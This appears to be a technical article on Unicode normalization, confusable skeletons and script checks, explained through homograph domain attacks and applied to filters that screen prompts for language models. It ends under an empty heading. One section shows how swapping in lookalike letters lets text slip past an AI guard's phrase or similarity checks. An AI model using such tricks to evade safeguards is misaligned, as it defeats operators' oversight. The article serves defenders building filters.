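# Input canonicalization for AI safety filters: lessons from lookalike domain names

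## How lookalike text deceives people and software

Input canonicalization means converting different encodings of the same text into one agreed form before a program checks it. It is needed because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character of the world's writing systems, gives different numbers to many characters that look the same. Two pieces of text can therefore look identical to a person but be different text to a program. Companies put filters in front of language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a filter that catches a phrase in its ordinary spelling may miss it after someone swaps in a few lookalike letters. Browser makers and the registries that manage domain names faced a version of this problem about twenty years ago, when people began registering lookalikes of well-known web addresses. Many of the tools for handling disguised text, and much of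 what engineers know about how those tools fail, come from that episode.

### A second apple.com

In April 2017 the web developer Xudong Zheng published a link to his own site, which Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed as apple.com. He explained in *Phishing with Unicode Domains* (2017) that every letter before the dot came from the Cyrillic alphabet.

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode calls each number a code point and writes it in hexadecimal after "U+", so the Latin small letter a is U+0061. The shape that a font draws for a code point is a glyph. Writing systems such as Latin, Cyrillic and Han (Chinese characters) are called scripts. Unicode gives Latin and Cyrillic letters separate code points even when they look the same, so the Cyrillic small letter a is U+0430. Apple's name in Latin letters is U+0061, U+0070, U+0070, U+006C, U+0065. Zheng's lookalike used U+0430,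 U+0440, U+0440, U+04CF, U+0435. The two sequences share no code points, yet Chrome and Firefox drew them so alike that a reader could not tell them apart.

Confusables, also called homoglyphs, are characters or strings that look the same, or nearly the same, but have different code points. They may sound nothing alike. In Zheng's domain name, the letter that looks like p is the Russian letter for r, and the one that looks like l is the palochka, a letter used in several languages of the Caucasus.

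Buying such a name took no special access. The Domain Name System, which turns names into network addresses, works in practice only with ASCII, the old character set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and some punctuation. An internationalized domain name (IDN), one with characters outside ASCII, therefore needs an ASCII spelling, which the Punycode encoding provides. The browser converts each label (a part of the name between dots) that has non-ASCII characters into the prefix xn-- followed by ASCII characters. For example, öbb.at becomes xn--bb-eka.at, according to *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Zheng registered his name as xn--80ak6aa92e.com, so requests for the two names went to different servers, his and Apple's. The confusion arose when the browser converted the Punycode back into letters for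 the address bar.

Chrome, Firefox and Opera already used Punycode to display most mixed-script labels, meaning labels whose characters do not all belong to one script. If Zheng had replaced only the first letter, Chrome would have shown xn--pple-43d.com. A label entirely in Cyrillic passed this check because it used only one script. A string like this, written in one script but resembling a string in another, is called a whole-script confusable.

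Zheng told the developers of Chrome and Firefox on 20 January 2017. Chrome's developers had a fix by 24 March and released it in version 58, and Chrome now shows the name in Punycode. Firefox did not make the same change, and the discussion in *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, from Firefox's maker Mozilla, shows why. One developer drafted a patch that would have barred the palochka, and the reviewer asked whether legitimate Cyrillic names might need the letter. Gervase Markham, who defended Mozilla's policy, argued that the .com registry was responsible because it had accepted the name. He also argued that restricting Cyrillic because some of its letters resemble Latin ones would make it a second-class script. In August 2024, a test version of Firefox 130 still displayed Zheng's address as apple.com, according to Mozilla's *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped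 working*.

### Homograph attacks before 2017

*The Homograph Attack*, a 2002 article by Gabrilovich and Gontmakher in *Communications of the ACM*, gave the name "homograph attack" to registering a domain name that looks like a trusted one but has different code points. The article starts from a real fraud. On 7 April 2000, somebody put up a page in the style of the news service Bloomberg announcing a takeover of the company PairGain. The link to the page showed only a numerical address, yet PairGain's shares rose 31% before they collapsed. A link that seemed to read bloomberg.com would have been harder to doubt.

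To prove the point, they legally registered a microsoft.com spelled with a Russian c and o through an ordinary seller of domain names, as Gabrilovich recorded on a web page also titled *The Homograph Attack*. Most browsers at the time needed an add-on to display it. The designers of international names had already banned many troublesome characters, such as the numerous variants of the hyphen, but they could not ban the Russian letters c and o. Among other remedies, the article proposed a map of identical letters that a browser could use to check whether a requested name collided with one already registered. Unicode's skeleton, a string that is the same for lookalikes, standardizes this approach.

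By 2005 most browsers other than Internet Explorer could display international domain names without extra software. That January the security researcher Eric Johanson reported a lookalike of paypal.com in Mozilla's *Protect against homograph attacks (spoofing using punycode IDNs)*. Its first "a" was Cyrillic, and its encoded form was xn--pypal-4ve.com. He publicized the problem on 6 February at the hacker conference ShmooCon and in *state of homograph attacks* (2005), a post to the security mailing list Full Disclosure. Opera's developers replied that warnings on every international name would infuriate Chinese and Japanese users, and that registrars should limit the characters they accept. A participant in the Mozilla thread suggested that the browser canonicalize the name itself, since it could not rely on the registrar to have done so, and then look for letters from scripts that share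 letter shapes.

Firefox at first showed international names in their own letters only under top-level domains (endings such as .org) whose registries had rules against lookalikes. The list had 21 entries when CircleID, an internet-industry site, reported the change. Many legitimate names under other endings therefore appeared as gibberish, and many new endings were coming. In 2012, according to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, Firefox added a test of whether a label's scripts belonged together. Whole-script lookalikes, such as "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic, pass that test, according to the same page, and Zheng used this gap.

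There is little evidence of harm from lookalike domain names. For *Cutting through the Confusion* (2006), Holgers, Watson and Gribble recorded nine days of web traffic from 828 machines in a university computer science department, and none visited a lookalike site. The researchers also searched for registered lookalikes of popular domains and found that 44.5% served advertisements and 1.3% imitated the genuine site. None of the imitations tried to extract sensitive information. Most of the names only swapped Latin letters, such as a capital I for a small l. The traffic sample is narrow and would probably miss an attack aimed at a single person. Still, Markham wrote in 2017 that he had yet to see anyone lose anything of value to a whole-script lookalike, and that phishers made enough money without the trick.

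### A filter in front of a language model

A language model's tokenizer first splits text into tokens, each of which may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a single character. It then replaces each token with a number, and the model computes its reply from those numbers. A familiar English word is usually one or two tokens, but replacing one of its letters with a Cyrillic lookalike tends to break it into fragments that rarely occur together. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a review of attacks on detectors of machine-written text, links the detectors' errors to this change in tokenization.

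Many products also have a guard, a rule or classifier that screens text going into or out of the model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that receives the user's prompt before the model does. It assesses the prompt under a written policy, called a constitution, that sets out what counts as unsafe, and returns a verdict with a score for each category of harm. The application decides what to do with the verdict, since a consumer chatbot and a research tool may need different thresholds.

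The simplest filter is a rule that searches for a phrase. Suppose a bank requires a human clerk to handle any request about a wire transfer, and enforces this with a rule that flags "wire transfer". The rule compares code points, so if the a in "transfer" is the Cyrillic letter U+0430 instead of the Latin letter U+0061, the rule finds no match and the request goes straight to the model. A clerk who later read the log would still see "wire transfer".

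Guards that measure similarity instead of looking for exact phrases are less brittle, but lookalike characters can still defeat them. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) presents a guard that works partly by retrieving similar known attacks, and it lists as a limitation that character substitutions can lower the similarity score below the detection threshold. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measures the effect on a detector of machine-written text. Lookalike letters defeated the detector 41% of the time, and mapping them back to Latin cut that to 2%. The detector was poor, also labelling 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-made, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a good guard.

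The model behind the guard may read lookalike characters better than the guard does. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a search for lookalikes that would defeat language models but leave exam-style questions readable to people. Many candidates failed because the most popular models recognized the substitute and read it as the original character. Some succeeded, including a version of the digit 7 that people read easily but Google's Gemini did not recognize. Defenders have a problem when the guard misses a phrase that the model understands.

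### Identifiers and open text

In Zheng's case, the software compared the names correctly, but the person mistook one for the other. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the standard on lookalike names, starts from the observation that a machine can easily distinguish any two character sequences, while a person may find it very difficult. A browser can therefore help by showing Punycode in the address bar, where the user can see the difference.

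With the bank's rule, the filter makes the error. It correctly treats the two spellings of "wire transfer" as different strings, but it misses the request because the clerk, and quite possibly the model, read the phrase as the customer meant it. Changing how the text is displayed would not help, because nobody is looking at a screen when the filter runs. The filter has to treat two lookalike phrases as the same, whereas a browser has to keep two lookalike names apart.

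Domain names and AI filters also differ in what a defender can forbid. A domain name is an identifier, a string that refers to at most one specific thing in a given application, and the Unicode Consortium recommends restricting the characters that identifiers may contain. This restriction does little harm because, as the standard notes, people can still use those characters in ordinary documents. If a registry refuses a name, the applicant can pick another. Restrictions still have some effect on existing names. A Chrome developer estimated that the 2017 fix changed the display of about 2,800 of roughly a million international names under .com.

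Prompts contain all kinds of ordinary text, including pasted contracts, formulas and chat logs, and a Russian programmer's question will routinely mix Cyrillic sentences with Latin code. A mixed-script test that works tolerably on a five-letter domain label would therefore constantly flag ordinary prompts. A guard also has nothing quite like a browser's list of popular sites to compare text against, because its policy concerns meaning. *HaloGuard 1.0* states that sensitive vocabulary alone is not enough evidence of harm.

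Text can also be encoded inconsistently without any intent to deceive. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of 5,717 Kazakh prompts for testing the safety of language models, converts its text to a standard Unicode form because inconsistent encoding of the special letters of Kazakh Cyrillic can break string matching.

### Rewriting, refusing and flagging

A list of every disguised spelling would be too long for the bank's rule to use. Holgers and colleagues counted 32,459,975,614,080 strings confusable with "Microsoft Corporation" under the Unicode tables of their day. Canonicalization avoids the list by applying a function C that maps different encodings of the same text to one form. The rule then searches for C(phrase) inside C(message). If C turns the Cyrillic a into the Latin one, both spellings of "wire transfer" become identical and the rule fires.

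Such a function should be deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. It should also be idempotent, meaning that C(C(x)) = C(x), so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports both properties for the cleaning steps it runs before a text classifier's tokenizer.

Mapping lookalike characters to Latin letters also discards information. In a Russian sentence, it converts some letters and leaves the rest, producing a jumble of Latin and Cyrillic. An engineer can limit the damage by running the check on a normalized copy and keeping the user's original for everything else.

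When a check finds something suspicious, the operator can rewrite the text, refuse it or flag it. Rewriting means sending the canonical form to the model, which is harmless for a stray typographic variant but harmful for the Russian sentence. Domain registries refuse bad names. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends something similar for prompts, but only in high-risk settings, where it would disallow invisible and control characters unless they are visibly escaped. For other text, the paper suggests inspecting the raw and canonical versions side by side, logging every code point that normalization dropped or remapped, and raising an alert when the raw version contained hidden characters.

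This kind of alert leaves the user's words intact, but it doesn't block anything until a person or another rule acts on it. If operators extend it to lookalike letters, it could also flag an English physics question that contains a Greek alpha. A service with millions of users would have many such false positives, meaning harmless text that a check flags, blocks or alters.

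## Unicode normalization forms and the order of checks

Part of the function C that the bank's rule needs already exists. Unicode defines four standard mappings, called normalization forms, and most programming languages include them. They address a narrower problem than lookalikes, which is that Unicode lets people encode the same text in more than one way.

### The four forms

A program can store the letter é as one code point, U+00E9. It can also store it as the letter e (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301), which attaches to the character before it. Both are correct Unicode and display as é, but a rule that compares code points treats the two encodings of "café" as different words.

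*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026) describes two kinds of equivalence between such sequences. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike, as the two encodings of é do. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that stand for the same thing but may look different, such as the ligature ﬁ and the letters f and i, or a superscript ⁵ and an ordinary 5.

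The names of the forms follow from this. NFD and NFC use canonical equivalence only, and the K in NFKD and NFKC stands for compatibility. D means that the result stays decomposed into base letters and marks, and C that the algorithm composes them again where it can. The algorithm has up to three steps:

1. Decompose. Replace each character with the sequence that Unicode's data files list for it, and repeat until nothing more comes apart. NFD and NFC use only the canonical entries, while NFKD and NFKC use the compatibility entries as well.
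2. Reorder. Every combining mark has a number, its combining class, and the algorithm sorts each run of marks by that number. A dot above and a dot below then end up in the same order, whichever the writer typed first.
3. Recompose, for NFC and NFKC only. Starting from the front of the string, replace a letter and its mark with a single code point wherever Unicode has a canonical one.

*Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026), a paper on software for comparing transcriptions, illustrates all four forms with the long s of old printing (ſ, U+017F) followed by a combining dot below (U+0323). NFD and NFC leave both code points unchanged. NFKD replaces the long s with an ordinary s and keeps the dot separate. NFKC makes the same replacement, then merges the s and the dot into ṣ (U+1E63).

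| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point (U+00E9) | U+0065 U+0301 | unchanged | U+0065 U+0301 | unchanged |
| é as two code points (U+0065 U+0301) | unchanged | U+00E9 | unchanged | U+00E9 |
| Ligature ﬁ (U+FB01) | unchanged | unchanged | f, i | f, i |
| Fullwidth Ａ (U+FF21), used in East Asian typesetting | unchanged | unchanged | A | A |
| Superscript ⁵ (U+2075) | unchanged | unchanged | 5 | 5 |
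| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The Cyrillic а has no decomposition in Unicode's data, so no normalization form turns it into a Latin a. A filter that runs NFKC will catch a phrase typed in fullwidth letters, but NFKC leaves all five code points of Zheng's false apple.com unchanged. Unicode's designers kept such letters separate so that programs could lowercase text correctly. The Unicode Consortium points out in its core specification that Latin B and Greek Β look the same in most fonts but have different lowercase forms, b and β. To catch the Cyrillic а, a filter needs a separate table of confusables, which maps certain characters differently from NFKC.

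NFKC can also change what a text means. For example, it turns "10⁵ cells" into "105 cells". Whistler warns that the two K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting everything to capitals, which helps to identify the core of a text but is not always an appropriate edit. NFC is much safer because it only merges sequences that should look the same. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, recommends it for all content. A filter can therefore usually apply NFC to the text itself, but it should apply NFKC to a comparison copy, a normalized copy made only for checking.

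### Case folding

Most filters should also ignore the difference between capital and lowercase letters. Lowercasing works for English but not for every script. Greek, for instance, has two lowercase sigmas, σ and the ς that ends a word, which share the capital Σ, and lowercasing leaves them distinct. Unicode therefore defines case folding, which maps all case variants of a character to one form. That form is usually the lowercase letter, but Cherokee letters fold to capitals because Unicode added their lowercase versions later.

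The German ß is normally capitalized as "SS", so case folding maps ß to "ss", and "heiß" matches "HEISS". But "Maße" (dimensions) also matches "Masse" (mass). *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (Phillips, 2026), a W3C draft on string matching, notes that the original spelling cannot be recovered from the folded one. Programs therefore typically keep the original alongside the folded copy.

Turkish has a dotted i, whose capital is İ, and a dotless ı, whose capital is I. Default folding turns every I into a dotted i, so "TOPKAPI", the name of the palace in Istanbul, folds to "topkapi" and doesn't match "topkapı". Unicode has an alternative folding for Turkic languages that turns I into ı. If the bank used it on English text, "WIRE TRANSFER" would fold to "wıre transfer" and the rule would miss it. Programs often don't know what language a text is in, and the Unicode Consortium advises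 using the default folding everywhere when they don't.

### Applying a mapping twice

A message usually passes through several programs, and each may normalize it as a precaution. This does no harm if the mapping is idempotent, meaning that a second pass changes nothing. All four Unicode normalization forms are idempotent, and so is case folding, but a mapping that combines normalization with case folding may not be.

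Suppose R decomposes a string with NFD, folds its case and then applies NFKC. According to the Unicode core specification, R(R(x)) ≠ R(x) for some strings. One of them is the character ㎒ (U+3392), a compact megahertz sign for East Asian text. Case folding doesn't change the sign, because it has no lowercase version. NFKC then expands it to "MHz", and only a second pass folds the capitals to produce "mhz". A rule that searches for "mhz" would therefore miss the sign if R were applied only once.

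The Unicode Consortium gives two remedies. A program can fold and normalize the text again, or it can use NFKC_Casefold, a ready-made mapping that already includes the results of the repeated steps. NFKC_Casefold also deletes normally invisible characters, which is fine for usernames but damages some ordinary writing.

Changing case can also undo normalization. Unicode has a single code point for a small j with a caron (ǰ) but none for the capital, so uppercasing splits the letter into a J and a separate caron. If a combining dot below follows the original letter, the two marks end up in the wrong order, and the program has to normalize again.

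Engineers can find most of these faults by running the whole chain twice on every assigned character and comparing the results. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* lists 172,848 characters, few enough for a computer to test quickly. The test would miss faults that arise only from particular neighbouring characters, as with ǰ.

### The check-then-use rule

The core specification describes a security module that screens for prohibited text but misses the same characters in an alternative form. If a later module treats the two forms as equivalent, the prohibited text gets through. To prevent this when a check examines the normalized text N(x), either whatever acts on the text must also receive N(x), or nothing after the check may apply a further mapping.

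Let x be the incoming text, N the mapping that runs before the check, and M the combined effect of all the mappings that run after it.

- If the check passes on N(x), the last component acts on M(N(x)). That is the text the check examined only if M(N(x)) = N(x).
- If the check passes on the original x, the last component acts on M(x). The verdict still applies to M(x) if N(M(x)) = N(x) for every x, because the check would then have given the same verdict on M(x). When nothing runs after the check, M(x) = x and the condition holds automatically.

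These conditions also show which later mappings are harmless. Whistler lists the chains of normalizations that are equivalent to a single one, and applying NFC after NFKC gives the same result as NFKC alone. It is therefore safe to check the NFKC form before a database applies NFC, but not to check the NFC form before a database applies NFKC.

A harmless example is a college help desk with a rule that sends every message containing the word "certificate" to the registrar.

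1. A student copies a sentence from a PDF in which the "fi" of "certificate" is the single character ﬁ.
2. The rule lowercases the message and searches for "certificate". Lowercasing doesn't affect the ligature, so the rule finds nothing and the message goes to the general inbox.
3. The help desk's database applies NFKC to everything it saves, and stores the word with an ordinary f and i.
4. A clerk searching the database a week later finds a message that plainly contains "certificate" and never reached the registrar.

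Here N is lowercasing and M is NFKC. If the rule applies NFKC before lowercasing and searching, it matches in step 2, and the database's later normalization makes no difference. A guard has the same weakness as the help desk if it screens one version of a prompt and the model receives another.

Even when nothing runs after the check, passing on the original can go wrong if N has erased a difference that matters. Say a shop's software automatically approves orders of up to 30 units, and a customer asks for 2⁵. The NFKC copy contains 25, so the order passes, but the packer reads the original and ships 32. If the software passed on the normalized copy, the customer would get 25 units instead of 32. The software should stop and ask whenever N(x) differs from x in a field where the difference matters.

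Whistler notes that joining two normalized strings may produce an unnormalized one. For example, "Cafe" and a string that begins with a combining acute accent can both be in NFC, but joining them puts the accent after the e, and the next normalization turns the two into é. Software that checks a user's text and then inserts it into a template should therefore check the assembled text as well.

### Documented failures

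*Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking* (Spotify, 2013) describes the best-documented failure. Spotify allowed Unicode usernames and stored a canonical version of each so that BigBird and bigbird could not belong to different people. Some years before 2013, a user wrote on the support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum manager challenged him to take over the manager's account, and within minutes it had a new password and an extra playlist.

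Spotify's engineers explain the method with a hypothetical victim named bigbird. The attacker registered the same name in small raised capitals. The canonical-name function converted this to BIGBIRD, which nobody had taken, so the system created the account. When the attacker requested a password reset, the function again ran once, and the email went to the attacker's own address. When the attacker followed the link, the function ran a second time on its own output and returned bigbird, so the system applied the new password to the victim's account. The uniqueness check had used N(x), while the password change used N(N(x)).

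Spotify's function came from Twisted, a Python networking framework, which had implemented a published procedure for cleaning up names in the chat protocol XMPP. The procedure was meant to be idempotent, but its specification covered only characters in Unicode 3.2, and the raised capitals were added later. Neither Twisted nor Spotify checked for newer characters. Twisted had originally rejected them only because a standard Python library raised an error on them. Python 2.5 changed the library so that it no longer raised the error, and a routine upgrade created the vulnerability.

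As a stopgap, Spotify accepted a new username only if it was already equal to its canonical form, which excluded names with capital letters, such as BigBird. The final fix allowed capital letters again. It applied the old canonicalization function to a name, then to the result, and rejected the name if the two outputs differed. The engineers looked for incorrect canonical names and found that only a handful of accounts had been compromised.

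Two components that both apply NFKC can still produce different text from the same message if they use different versions of Unicode. Since version 4.1, normalizing a string has given the same result in every version that includes all of its characters. But a program with older tables leaves newer characters unchanged, and Unicode 18.0 alone added 13,047 characters.

MITRE's *CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers the broader mistake of validating input before canonicalizing it. In its example, a program accepts any file path that starts with an approved folder and only then resolves the path, including the two dots that mean "go up one level". A path can therefore start in the approved folder and end outside it. The corrected code resolves the path before testing it. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, since the second decoding can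 bring back something that the check would have refused. The entry establishes that the mistake recurs but lists its prevalence as undetermined. OpenSSF's *CWE-180*, part of a guide to secure Python programming, applies the same advice to Unicode strings.

At the Black Hat USA security conference in 2025, Barnett and Barnett, in *Lost In Translation*, compared web systems to the children's game of telephone, in which each player passes on what they think they heard. A web request goes through a chain of components, and each may interpret its characters differently. The talk covered five sources of trouble:

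- Decoding errors, as when a component reads a character of several bytes as several characters.
- Truncation, in which a component keeps only part of a character's number.
- Confusables.
- Changes of case.
- Combining marks.

The confusables in the talk affect the choice of N because M may include a lookalike mapping that N lacks. No normalization form maps lookalikes to each other, but some software that converts Unicode to an older character set replaces characters it cannot represent with similar-looking ones. Barnett and Barnett recommend normalizing before any security logic, validating the decoding of web addresses and confirming which normalization forms a system uses.

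### Mapping or refusing in domain names

The 2003 standard for internationalized domain names maps unusual characters to ordinary ones, while the 2008 standard refuses them. The Internet Society (2003) published the original standard, Internationalizing Domain Names in Applications, or IDNA2003. It maps a name before converting it to Punycode, changing ÖBB.at to öbb.at, for example, and removing most invisible characters. Like the procedure that failed at Spotify, it covers only Unicode 3.2. According to the standard, it was meant for domain names and not for free text.

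IDNA2008, the revision that took effect in 2010, has no such mapping. It disallows about 8,000 characters that IDNA2003 had accepted, including all capital letters, fullwidth and halfwidth variants, symbols and punctuation, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ*. Registrants now know exactly which string they have registered. The revision can also keep up with new versions of Unicode, because it computes the status of most characters from their properties.

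But people still type capital letters into browsers, and old web pages still contain links written for IDNA2003. IDNA2008 lets each program apply its own mapping before looking up a name, and these mappings can disagree. In the FAQ's example, Alice sends Bob a link to TÜRKIYE.com. Her browser lowercases it in the Turkish way to türkıye.com, and his lowercases it to türkiye.com, so Bob may arrive at a different and possibly malicious site. The Unicode Consortium wrote Unicode Technical Standard #46 (UTS #46) to bridge IDNA2003 and IDNA2008. It defines a single mapping for all programs to run before the IDNA2008 steps, and it still accepts symbols.

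| Name in a link | IDNA2003 | IDNA2008 | UTS #46, as browsers now apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| öbb.at | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| ÖBB.at | becomes öbb.at | refused | becomes öbb.at |
| √.com | accepted | refused | accepted |
| faß.de | becomes fass.de | accepted as faß.de | accepted as faß.de |

Refusing symbols in domain names did little to stop lookalikes. The FAQ cites Google data in which removing symbols and punctuation cut spoofing opportunities by about 0.000016%, weighted by frequency. In another Google study of a billion web pages, the 277 most common confusable addresses all relied on letters or digits. The organization that cites these figures preferred to keep the symbols, but the figures are easy to explain, since IDNA2008 allows lookalike letters such as the Cyrillic а.

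Four characters, which Unicode calls deviation characters, caused more difficulty because IDNA2003 and IDNA2008 both accept them but interpret them differently. They are ß, the Greek final sigma ς, and two invisible characters, the zero-width non-joiner and the zero-width joiner, which affect how neighbouring letters connect. IDNA2003 turns ß into ss and ς into σ, and deletes the invisible characters. IDNA2008 keeps all four, though it allows the invisible ones only in certain contexts. A link to faß.de could therefore lead to fass.de or xn--fa-hia.de, which different people could own.

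UTS #46 originally offered a transitional mode, which treated the four characters as IDNA2003 had, and a non-transitional mode, which kept them. Firefox and Safari switched to the non-transitional mode in 2016 but Chrome did not, so for years typing faß.de opened different sites in Chrome and Firefox. Discussing Firefox's change on Mozilla's bug tracker, a Chrome developer leaned towards continuing to map ß to ss. He was also wary of preserving the joiners because he thought the context rules would be an imperfect defence.

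*Intent to Ship* (Acer, November 2022) proposed that Chrome follow the other two browsers in version 110. The risk was that existing links would start to lead somewhere else. Chrome's data showed that fewer than 0.001% of typed or pasted addresses contained one of the four characters. Only one such name, fußball.de, had more than 50 visits in 28 days, and its owner also had fussball.de. Those figures left out clicks on links, and Acer had no data on files that web pages load from affected addresses. Chrome's developers approved the change anyway and added a warning message for affected pages.

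All three browsers now use the non-transitional mode, according to the notes for a domain-name library from the browser project Servo. Chrome adopted the context rules for joiners later than Firefox and Safari, which had long enforced them by version 143, the Chrome release planned for the change in a proposal on its feature tracker (Chromestatus, 2025, *Intent to Ship*). To gauge the risk, a developer searched a large archive of web pages and decoded about 59,000 distinct Punycode hosts. Only one contained a joiner, and it came from a broken link.

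Software outside the browser can still convert a name at the wrong moment, or more than once. An individual proposal to the IETF, which develops internet standards, would have programs convert each name "exactly once", when they hand it to the system that looks up its address. The proposal specifies UTS #46 in non-transitional mode, with tables from Unicode 15.1 or later.

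## The Unicode confusable skeleton and script checks

To catch the Cyrillic а, the bank's rule still needs a table of lookalikes. The Unicode Consortium publishes one with *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard #39, or UTS #39), whose version 18 appeared on 27 August 2026. The standard defines two main tools, each of which catches disguises that the other misses. Skeletons show whether two strings look alike, and script checks show whether a single string mixes writing systems.

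The table is a text file called confusables.txt. A typical line, "0441 ; 0063 ; MA", maps the Cyrillic с (U+0441) to the Latin c (U+0063). The MA no longer means anything and remains only so that older programs can read the file. The Unicode 16 version of the file had about 6,565 mappings, according to the developer paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

### Computing a skeleton

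Unicode calls the target of a mapping the character's prototype. A prototype can be longer than one character: that of the ligature œ is o followed by e. A character that the file does not list is its own prototype. To compute the skeleton of a string, a program takes four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete default-ignorable characters, meaning those that normally display as nothing.
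3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. The table below follows the Latin "paypal" and a copy whose first "a" is Cyrillic, as in the fake paypal.com of 2005.

| Step | paypal, all Latin | pаypal, first а Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 **0430** 0079 0070 0061 006C |
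| 1. NFD | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2. Delete ignorable characters | unchanged | unchanged |
| 3. Replace with prototypes | unchanged | 0070 **0061** 0079 0070 0061 006C |
| 4. NFD | unchanged | unchanged |

Both columns end in the same six code points, so the strings are confusable.

The two NFD steps do nothing here, but other strings need them. The Russian letter ё looks like the Latin ë. Step 1 splits each into a base letter and the same two dots, and the entry for the Cyrillic е then makes them equal, so the file doesn't need a separate entry for ё. Step 4 is needed because a replacement can leave combining marks in the wrong order. For example, the file used to map ≑, an equals sign with a dot above and a dot below, to the equals sign followed by the upper dot and then the lower one, but NFD puts the lower dot first. Step 4 fixed the order every time, and a working group of the Unicode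 Consortium corrected the entry in early 2026.

A service with a million usernames can check a new name quickly by storing the skeleton of each existing name and looking up the new name's skeleton in that list, without comparing the new name with all the others. The Unicode Consortium likens a skeleton to a hash code, which programs use to find matching records and don't show to users.

### Text that runs right to left

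Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so a program may store characters in a different order from the one on the screen. Two strings can therefore look the same even if their characters are stored in different orders. To account for this, the full definition, bidiSkeleton, takes a string and the paragraph direction and arranges the characters in the order a screen would show them. It then puts each combining mark back after its letter, flips characters such as < that appear mirrored in right-to-left text, and runs the four steps above. The word "skeleton" alone means the version for left-to-right paragraphs.

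One of the standard's examples compares two strings. The first contains, in order, a Latin A, the digit 1, a less-than sign and a dotted Hebrew letter. The second contains a Greek capital alpha, the same Hebrew letter with a different dot, a greater-than sign and the digit 1. In a left-to-right paragraph, everything after the alpha appears in reverse order, so the 1 appears beside the alpha and the greater-than sign appears as a less-than sign. The two strings then look alike and have the same skeleton. In a right-to-left paragraph, they look different.

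Reordering takes time, so the standard lets a program skip it for left-to-right text that has no letters from right-to-left scripts. But such text may still need reordering, because an invisible Unicode control character makes Latin letters run right to left. The action items that the Unicode Consortium (2026) published in November include adding that character's class, and three others, to the classes that rule out skipping in version 19.

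### Which scripts a string belongs to

The script check needs only one string. Unicode's data files list the scripts that use each character, and the algorithm widens these lists for East Asian text, where one writing system combines several scripts. A Han character, for example, also counts as Japanese and Korean. Digits, most punctuation and other shared characters count as belonging to every script. A string's resolved script set contains the scripts that all its characters have in common. If the set is empty, the string is mixed-script. Otherwise it is single-script, even if the set contains several scripts.

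The Unicode Consortium illustrates this mostly with the word "circle":

| String | Resolved script set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Circle" in Latin letters | Latin, Han with Latin | single-script |
| "Circle" in Cyrillic letters only | Cyrillic | single-script |
| "Circle" with three Latin and three Cyrillic letters | empty | mixed-script |
| "Circ1e" with the digit 1 | Latin, Han with Latin | single-script |
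| "Circle" in mathematical sans-serif letters only | all scripts | single-script |
| 〆切, Japanese for "deadline" | Han and four writing systems that use it | single-script |
| ねガ, a letter from each of the two Japanese syllabaries | Japanese | single-script |

Only one of the four disguised spellings of "Circle" is mixed-script. The digit and the mathematical letters pass the script check because they count as part of every script, and the Cyrillic word passes because all its letters are Cyrillic. All four have the same skeleton as the Latin word, apart from capitalization, so comparing skeletons with "Circle" would help with the three that the script check misses. Unlike the script check, though, the comparison requires choosing the target word in advance.

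Together, the two tools divide confusable pairs into classes:

- A pair is a single-script confusable if the resolved script sets overlap. "Paypal" and "paypa1" are an example. The standard's own is the Croatian word ljeto, "summer", which a writer can type with five code points or with four, because Unicode has a single character for lj.
- A pair is a mixed-script confusable if the sets have nothing in common, as with "paypal" and the copy that has a Cyrillic а.
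- A whole-script confusable is a mixed-script confusable in which each string is single-script by itself, such as "scope" in Latin letters and its Cyrillic imitation. Zheng's false apple.com was also of this kind.

### Restriction levels

Because some legitimate names mix scripts, the standard grades identifiers on six levels of strictness. Each level accepts everything the stricter levels accept, and an application chooses the loosest level it will allow.

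| Level | What it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | ASCII characters | circle |
| 2. Single Script | any single-script string | "scope" in Cyrillic |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin with Japanese, with Korean, or with Han and Bopomofo (phonetic letters used in Taiwan) | Tシャツ, Japanese for "T-shirt" |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other script in wide modern use, except Cyrillic or Greek | a Latin brand name joined to a Thai word |
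| 5. Minimally Restrictive | any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us, Teχ |
| 6. Unrestricted | characters outside the application's approved list | "circle" in mathematical letters |

The approved list in the last row is a separate tool. The Unicode Consortium recommends which characters to allow in identifiers, excluding obsolete, technical and invisible characters and any that NFKC would change. Under these recommendations, the word with the mathematical circle is on level 6. An application that uses the levels without an approved list would put it on level 2.

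The levels measure how much a string mixes scripts, which is only loosely related to how deceptive it is. Toys-Я-Us would fool nobody, but it ranks three levels worse than the Cyrillic "scope". Mixing Latin with Cyrillic or Greek is riskiest because those alphabets share so many letter shapes, which is presumably why level 4 excludes these combinations.

A similar check applies to digits. The Bengali digit four (৪) looks like an 8, so someone packing an order could read four units as eight. The algorithm identifies each digit's number system by its zero character and reports a problem if the string contains digits from more than one system. It would flag a number that combines ৪ with an ordinary 0, but not a ৪ by itself.

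### How the Consortium builds the table

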